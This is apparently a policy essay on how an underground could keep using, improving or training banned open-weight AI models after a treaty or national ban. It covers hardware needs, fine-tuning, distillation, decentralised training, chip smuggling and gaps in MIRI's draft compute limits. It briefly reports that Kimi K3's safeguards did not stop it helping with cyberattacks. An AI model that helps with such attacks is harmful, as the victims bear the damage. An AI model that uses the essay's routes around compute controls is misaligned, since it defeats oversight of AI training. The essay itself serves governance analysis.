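Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2 at attacking software but far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's account of the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI. Kimi K3 also completed a simulated attack on a network, and its safeguards didn't stop it from helping with either kind of work.

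The underground's starting capability therefore depends heavily on the date of a ban. Two closed models released in April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI has seen. If a treaty stopped open releases before anyone published weights as capable as those, the underground would start below that level, but a delay of several months could let it start above.

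There is much less evidence about biological weapons. *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?*, a 2025 essay, estimates that open-weight models able to help amateurs significantly would cause about 100,000 deaths a year on average. Most of those deaths come from a small added chance of a pandemic, which the essay puts at somewhat more than 0.1 per cent a year. It uses Covid's toll of about 30 million as a guide to how many people a pandemic would kill. A chance of 0.1 per cent would give 30,000 deaths a year, so a small change in the guess changes the total several times over. The essay calls its estimate quite uncertain because it depends on how many competent people would attempt an attack.

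### Computers that can run them

A model runs at a useful speed only if it fits into a computer's fast memory with some room to spare. The memory needs of hobbyists' models, 43 GB for 70 billion parameters and about 600 GB for a trillion, both work out at roughly 0.6 GB per billion parameters at 4 bits:

memory in GB ≈ 0.6 × billions of parameters

| Parameters | Memory at 4 bits | A machine that could run it |
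|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 5 GB | Everyday computer with 16 GB |
| 30 billion | 18 GB | Gaming computer with a 24 GB graphics card |
| 70 billion | 42 GB | Workstation, or a computer with two 24 GB cards |
| 400 billion | 240 GB | Workstation with 256 GB |
| 1 trillion | 600 GB | Server with eight 80 GB chips |
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3) | 1,680 GB | Two servers, each with eight 141 GB chips |

A server with eight such chips costs several hundred thousand dollars, so few individuals could run the largest models at full speed. But workstations are beginning to run models that used to need a server. Meta says Muse Spark Open can run on two linked Apple Mac Studio desktops, according to Vanguard. If that works as well as Meta claims, one person could run a leading open-weight model at home.

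Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which run faster because they use only some of their parameters for each token. Intelligibberish (2026), a blog and so a weak source, lists 30 to 40 tokens a second for an ordinary model with 27 billion parameters on a 24 GB gaming card, and 100 to 120 for a mixture of experts with 35 billion. The idle parameters still take up memory, so this design doesn't let anyone fit a larger model on the same card.

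Speed matters more for long tasks than for conversation. AISI let models use up to 100 million tokens in each attempt on a simulated network. At 100 tokens a second, a home computer would need more than 11 days to get through that many, though a real attempt would be shorter because much of the total is text the model reads, which computers process faster than text it writes. Someone with one gaming card could still try only a few of these tasks a month, while a hosted service could run many at once. AISI estimated that a full attempt with GLM-5.2 costs $46, so a criminal who could find a willing host would seldom need to buy a server.

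Underground hosts would have trouble getting enough chips. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand had used up its computing capacity. An underground host would face the same shortage and would also have to avoid most of the cloud companies that lawful developers use.

### How soon home computers catch up

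Good models currently reach home computers fairly quickly. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single top gaming card, costing less than $2,500, could run models of up to about 40 billion parameters that matched the best in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch warned that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests, so the lag in real use may be longer.

Osman (2026) was less optimistic in a more recent talk to AI engineers, *The Desktop Frontier*. He expected a model running on one 32 GB gaming card to match GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. AISI found GLM-5.2 comparable on short cyber tasks to a closed model from February 2026. If Osman is right, home users could run a model at that level around the end of 2027, nearly two years after the closed model came out.

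Both figures assume that developers keep publishing new small models. A card that a hobbyist bought in 2025 became more useful in 2026 because companies trained better models of the same size. If a treaty stopped those releases, the owner would be left with the best small model published before the ban. Better quantization might let the card run a slightly larger model, but most further improvement would have to come from buying more memory.

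*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of running a model at a given level of performance fell by a factor of five to ten each year. Part of this came from cheaper hardware and competition between companies. The paper attributes about a threefold yearly fall to more efficient models and software. An underground could keep using the efficient methods it already had, but it would lose most of the competition and perhaps the cheaper hardware.

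### Ageing chips and controls on sales

A government that wanted to limit the use of inherited models could restrict hardware as well as files. The restriction would work slowly, because chips last for years. If a share f of them fails each year and nobody can replace them, the share still working after t years is:

(1 − f)^t

If 5 per cent of chips failed each year, 77 per cent would still work after five years and 60 per cent after ten. At a 10 per cent failure rate, the shares would be 59 and 35 per cent. Graphics cards used at home for a few hours a day would probably last longer than chips that run around the clock in a data centre.

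Gaming cards would be especially hard to restrict. People buy them for lawful reasons, millions are already in homes, and most can run a small model. A government could limit the memory on new cards with little harm to games. This would keep home users from moving up to larger models, but it would not stop them from running models of up to 30 billion parameters.

The largest models are more vulnerable to such controls. They need chips that a few companies make and sell mainly to businesses, and their servers need spare parts and a lot of electricity. If inspectors registered those chips and traced resales, an underground host might keep an old server running with parts from other servers, but it would struggle to expand. After several years, the underground might still have many copies of the largest models but very few places to run them.

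### Fine-tuning and distillation

The simplest way to improve an inherited model is to fine-tune it. The amount of calculation follows a common rule:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × tokens of training text

Fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens, or about 800 books, takes 4.8 × 10^18 operations. A gaming graphics card capable of 10^14 operations a second would finish in about 44 hours if it ran at 30 per cent of that speed. GPT-4's original training took more than four million times as much computation. For the largest models, memory would be a bigger problem than time, because training a model takes more memory than running it.

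Fine-tuning works best when the model already has the relevant knowledge. The Counterfactual's *The Open-Weight Problem*, an explainer for people in policy, notes that users can specialise an open-weight model in a dangerous field. It also describes *Deep Ignorance*, a study in which researchers removed documents about biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. After further training on 300 million tokens of such documents, those models still scored well below ordinary ones on tests of the subject.

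The filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone supplied with a question, so filtering didn't make them safe. But the study suggests that volunteers would find it hard to add a body of expertise that the original developer had left out. The study tested small models, and nobody knows whether this finding holds for models a hundred times larger.

Volunteers could also use distillation, in which a large model writes training examples for a small one, to bring some of an inherited model's ability to ordinary computers. At 1,000 tokens a second, a server would write a billion tokens of examples in about 12 days. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on those examples would then take one gaming card about 18 days.

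To improve on the models it inherited, the underground would need to distil a better one. If closed models remained lawful, people could collect their answers, as American officials accuse Moonshot of doing. But closed models refuse many of the requests that matter most to criminals, so a model trained on their answers would learn little about those subjects. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is weak at attacking software, which would fit this pattern but remains a guess.

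### Better software and more time to think

People can also make a model more capable without changing its weights, by letting it reason for longer before answering, giving it tools such as a web browser, or having it try a task many times and keeping the best result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent gains increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, including using more computing power when a model answers.

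These methods suit an underground because much of the software would be lawful, and developers would keep improving it for use with lawful models. AISI made no special effort to maximize the performance of the open-weight models it tested, and thinks its results slightly underestimate them. An inherited model might therefore perform noticeably better two years after a ban than on the day the ban began.

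Reinforcement learning is the most promising form of further training. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics or code, and training makes it more likely to repeat the methods that led to correct answers. Most of the computation goes into generating these attempts, which many separate computers can do with little communication. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes the largest example at the time, in which the American start-up Prime Intellect used more than 800 computers or groups of computers to help train INTELLECT-2 from an existing open model with 32 billion parameters.

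None of this amounts to a new generation of models. Thousands of companies and researchers have been free to fine-tune open-weight models for years, with lawful access to chips and to each other's work, and the best closed models have stayed ahead. If fine-tuning alone could close the gap, somebody would probably have done it already. The leading developers also use the same techniques, with much more computing power and better base models.

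### Training a new model from scratch

Suppose that 1,000 volunteers each contribute a gaming card capable of 10^14 operations a second. The cards run for 90 days and spend 30 per cent of their capacity on useful work. Ninety days is 7.8 million seconds, so the total is:

1,000 × 10^14 × 0.3 × 7.8 million ≈ 2.3 × 10^23 operations

The volunteers could afford this training run. At 450 watts each, their cards would use about 970 megawatt-hours of electricity, which would cost $146,000 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. But training GPT-4 took around 2 × 10^25 operations, about 86 times as many as this run would.

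Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of about six each year. In "Algorithmic progress in language models" (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues gave an earlier estimate of about three for initial training alone. An 86-fold gap in computing power closes in 4.1 years at the slower rate and 2.5 years at the faster one.

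Counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023, the two rates give dates of April 2027 and September 2025, so on paper 1,000 gaming cards could train a model about as good as GPT-4 now or soon. Such a model would be of little use to an underground that could download a much better one. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model from December 2025, scores 146 on the ECI, compared with 126 for the original GPT-4, and Epoch AI estimates that training it took a fifth as many operations as training GPT-4.

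A more useful target is therefore DeepSeek-V3.2 itself, which took 4.2 × 10^24 operations, or 18 times the volunteers' total. Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24, or 25 times the total. The newest open models are stronger than both, so the underground would have to beat a higher target than these figures.

Spreading the work over many computers also wastes some computing power. Epoch AI cites experiments in which using eight groups of chips instead of one was equivalent to losing a third of the computing power. If every further eightfold increase wastes the same share, 1,000 separate computers would need about 3.8 times as much calculation as a data centre for the same result. This would widen the gap with DeepSeek-V3.2 from 18 times to 69 times.

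| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time to close an 18-fold gap | Time to close a 69-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 7.1 years | 10.4 years |
| 3 times | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 6 times | 1.6 years | 2.4 years |
| 20 times | 1.0 year | 1.4 years |

By then, the volunteers would only have matched a model they already had. They would also have needed training data, people able to fix a failed run, and 1,000 participants willing to stay connected for three months to a network the police could join.

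### How far decentralised training has got

Lawful groups are already training models over the internet, and their results give a better idea of what is practical. Their main difficulty is slow connections. In the simplest method, every computer holds a copy of the model, calculates changes to the weights from its share of the data, and exchanges those changes with the others after each step. Epoch AI calculates that for a model with 671 billion parameters, each exchange would take about eight days at a typical home upload speed of 60 Mbit/s, so the 235,000 exchanges needed for training would take about 5,000 years.

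Researchers have found ways around much of this. A method called DiLoCo lets each computer work alone for up to 500 steps before an exchange, with a small loss of quality. Other methods send the changes at lower precision or leave out the smallest ones. Prime Intellect combined DiLoCo with lower precision to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. This took 6 × 10^22 operations, about a quarter of the total in the 1,000-card example.

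INTELLECT-1 was technically impressive but weak. The institute puts it at about 98 on the ECI, far below GPT-4 and close to an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with similar computing power. The largest decentralised runs that Epoch found at the end of 2025 used up to 6 × 10^23 operations, about a thousandth of the estimate for the largest closed models.

In a larger project then under way, Covenant AI was training a model with 72 billion parameters on a network called Templar. Training such a model on a trillion tokens would take about 4.3 × 10^23 operations, a tenth of the total for DeepSeek-V3.2. Epoch estimates the network's useful speed at 9 × 10^17 operations a second, which in theory would be enough to exceed DeepSeek-V3.2's total in 90 days. No completed decentralised run in the analysis had come close to that total, which suggests that networks seldom sustain such a speed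 for months.

Gaming cards are also limited by their memory. Ordinary training takes roughly 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a 32 GB card can train a model of only about 2 billion parameters. To train anything larger, volunteers would have to divide the model among several cards, which requires more frequent communication. Pluralis Research, another start-up, has trained a model with 7.5 billion parameters this way on a volunteer network.

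The computing used in decentralised training runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for the largest closed models. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch doesn't expect that, because there wouldn't be enough volunteered computers. At its peak, Folding@home, which used volunteers' computers for medical research, could have completed about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. The hardware behind Bitcoin cost around $30 billion, which would buy enough AI chips for a training run of 3 × 10^27 operations.

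An underground would probably fall well short of both Folding@home and Bitcoin. Folding@home could advertise, and its volunteers broke no law. Bitcoin pays people for the computing power they contribute. To equal Folding@home's peak, an underground would need about 81,000 gaming cards working at the rate in the example. That is more than one card for every seven users in the middle estimate for a treaty with enforced possession offences, and many of those users would have only an ordinary laptop.

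Lawful decentralised training projects could still make a ban harder to enforce. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that governments find it easy to oversee training because large data centres are visible and belong to a few companies. Even a modest decentralised network would make oversight harder. If a treaty allowed such projects to continue until their models became dangerous, the underground could inherit their software and people who know how to use it.

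### Can open-weight users improve their models?

Scott Alexander thinks open weights are less dangerous than he once feared, because people with an open model "can use it but not improve upon it". Before the importance of computing power was clear, he and others worried that anyone with such a model could become a leading developer. He thinks the cost of training now prevents this.

The claim is too strong if taken literally, because hobbyists have published thousands of altered models, and some of the changes make a model better at a particular job. It is much closer to true for general ability. The best open-weight models come from companies such as Alibaba, Moonshot and Meta, and no group of volunteers has trained a model that competes with theirs.

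Rapid progress in efficiency is the main reason to doubt that this will last. Some analysts think efficiency for latecomers improves 20-fold or more each year, well above Epoch's estimate of sixfold, though such estimates vary greatly with the models and tests chosen. At a 20-fold annual improvement, 1,000 gaming cards could produce a model that matches DeepSeek-V3.2 in about a year and a half, even after the losses from decentralisation.

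But these rates describe an industry in which thousands of well-paid researchers run experiments on large numbers of chips, and many publish their results. Latecomers also learn from models that others have just released. An underground would benefit only as long as that work continued somewhere and reached the public, as it would under a national ban. Under a treaty that stopped such research, volunteers would have to find the improvements themselves, with far fewer people and chips. They might then gain at most 1.5 times a year, and at that rate they would need about ten years to reach DeepSeek-V3.2. Alexander's view is therefore most likely to be right under a strict treaty, and least likely if the law bans models but allows research.

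### Smuggled chips and MIRI's limits

A group with data-centre chips could do much more than one with gaming cards. Nvidia's H100, a common chip for AI training, performs about 10^15 operations a second, ten times as many as the gaming card in the example. With 1,000 H100s, a 90-day training run would perform 2.3 × 10^24 operations, more than half of the total used to train DeepSeek-V3.2.

Smuggling despite American export controls shows how hard it is to keep such chips from determined buyers. In "Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority" (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The run with 1,000 chips would need less than 1 per cent of the middle estimate.

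The comparison with chip smuggling is limited, because smugglers sold to companies that could use the chips openly once they arrived. An underground group would have to hide its chips for as long as it used them, and 1,000 H100s with their cooling draw more than a megawatt. They would also cost around $30 million. A group with those resources would look more like a secret company or a government programme than a network of volunteers.

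MIRI's draft treaty would prohibit any training run above 10^24 operations, and any further training of an existing model above 10^23. Anyone planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 would have to report it first. Owners of a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to keep it in a facility that inspectors monitor.

Training DeepSeek-V3.2 took four times as much computation as the draft allows for a training run. The draft would require people to report the run with 1,000 gaming cards. Someone with 16 H100s, just within the limit for unmonitored clusters, would need nearly 28 years at 30 per cent utilisation to match the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3.2. But 16 H100s are plenty for running or fine-tuning most inherited models, so the limit restricts training new models much more than using existing ones.

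Home computers are a gap in these limits, since a gaming card has only about a tenth of an H100's speed and inspectors would have no reason to visit its owner. The draft's ban on research would partly close this gap, because it covers more efficient training, decentralised training and methods suited to consumer hardware. It could slow progress considerably, but it couldn't remove methods that are already published.

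### With and without a sheltering state

The underground's strength relative to lawful AI depends on whether closed models keep improving. The ranges below are rough judgements that assume they will, at about the current pace. They start from AISI's figure of a four-to-seven-month gap and describe the best prohibited model that someone with suitable hardware could run.

| Case | Behind the best closed models after one year | After three years |
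|---|---|---|
| No sheltering state | 10–19 months | 28–43 months |
| A state with chips but no leading developer | 8–19 months | 15–36 months |
| A state with leading developers that publish weights | 4–12 months | 4–18 months |

Without a state to shelter it, the underground falls almost a month further behind every month. The upper estimates of the lag assume no improvement after the ban. The lower ones assume that fine-tuning and better software add six months of progress in the first year and a total of one year by the third. Narrow skills could improve more, especially coding or cyberattacks, where a program can check whether an attempt succeeded. A leak of closed weights could also eliminate the lag immediately for anyone with the hardware to run them.

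A state without a leading developer could still help the underground considerably. One comment on *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?* argues that North Korea probably couldn't train a leading model from scratch but might fine-tune one on a large scale. With 10,000 smuggled H100s, a state could complete 2.3 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, more than five times the total used to train DeepSeek-V3.2. Its engineers would still have to learn to use the chips well, and the government might prefer to keep the resulting model to itself.

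If a country with leading developers stayed outside the treaty and let them publish their models, the underground would get new models almost as quickly as people do today. The same goes for a national ban. In either case, a prohibited model could be nearly as capable as any that people could buy legally, though chip sanctions or better protection of closed models against distillation might widen the gap.

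A treaty that also stopped closed models from improving would reverse the pattern in the table. The underground would begin four to seven months behind the best lawful models and could slowly catch up through fine-tuning and better software. Its models would be no more capable than under a ban that let closed models advance, but defenders would have no newer AI to use against them.
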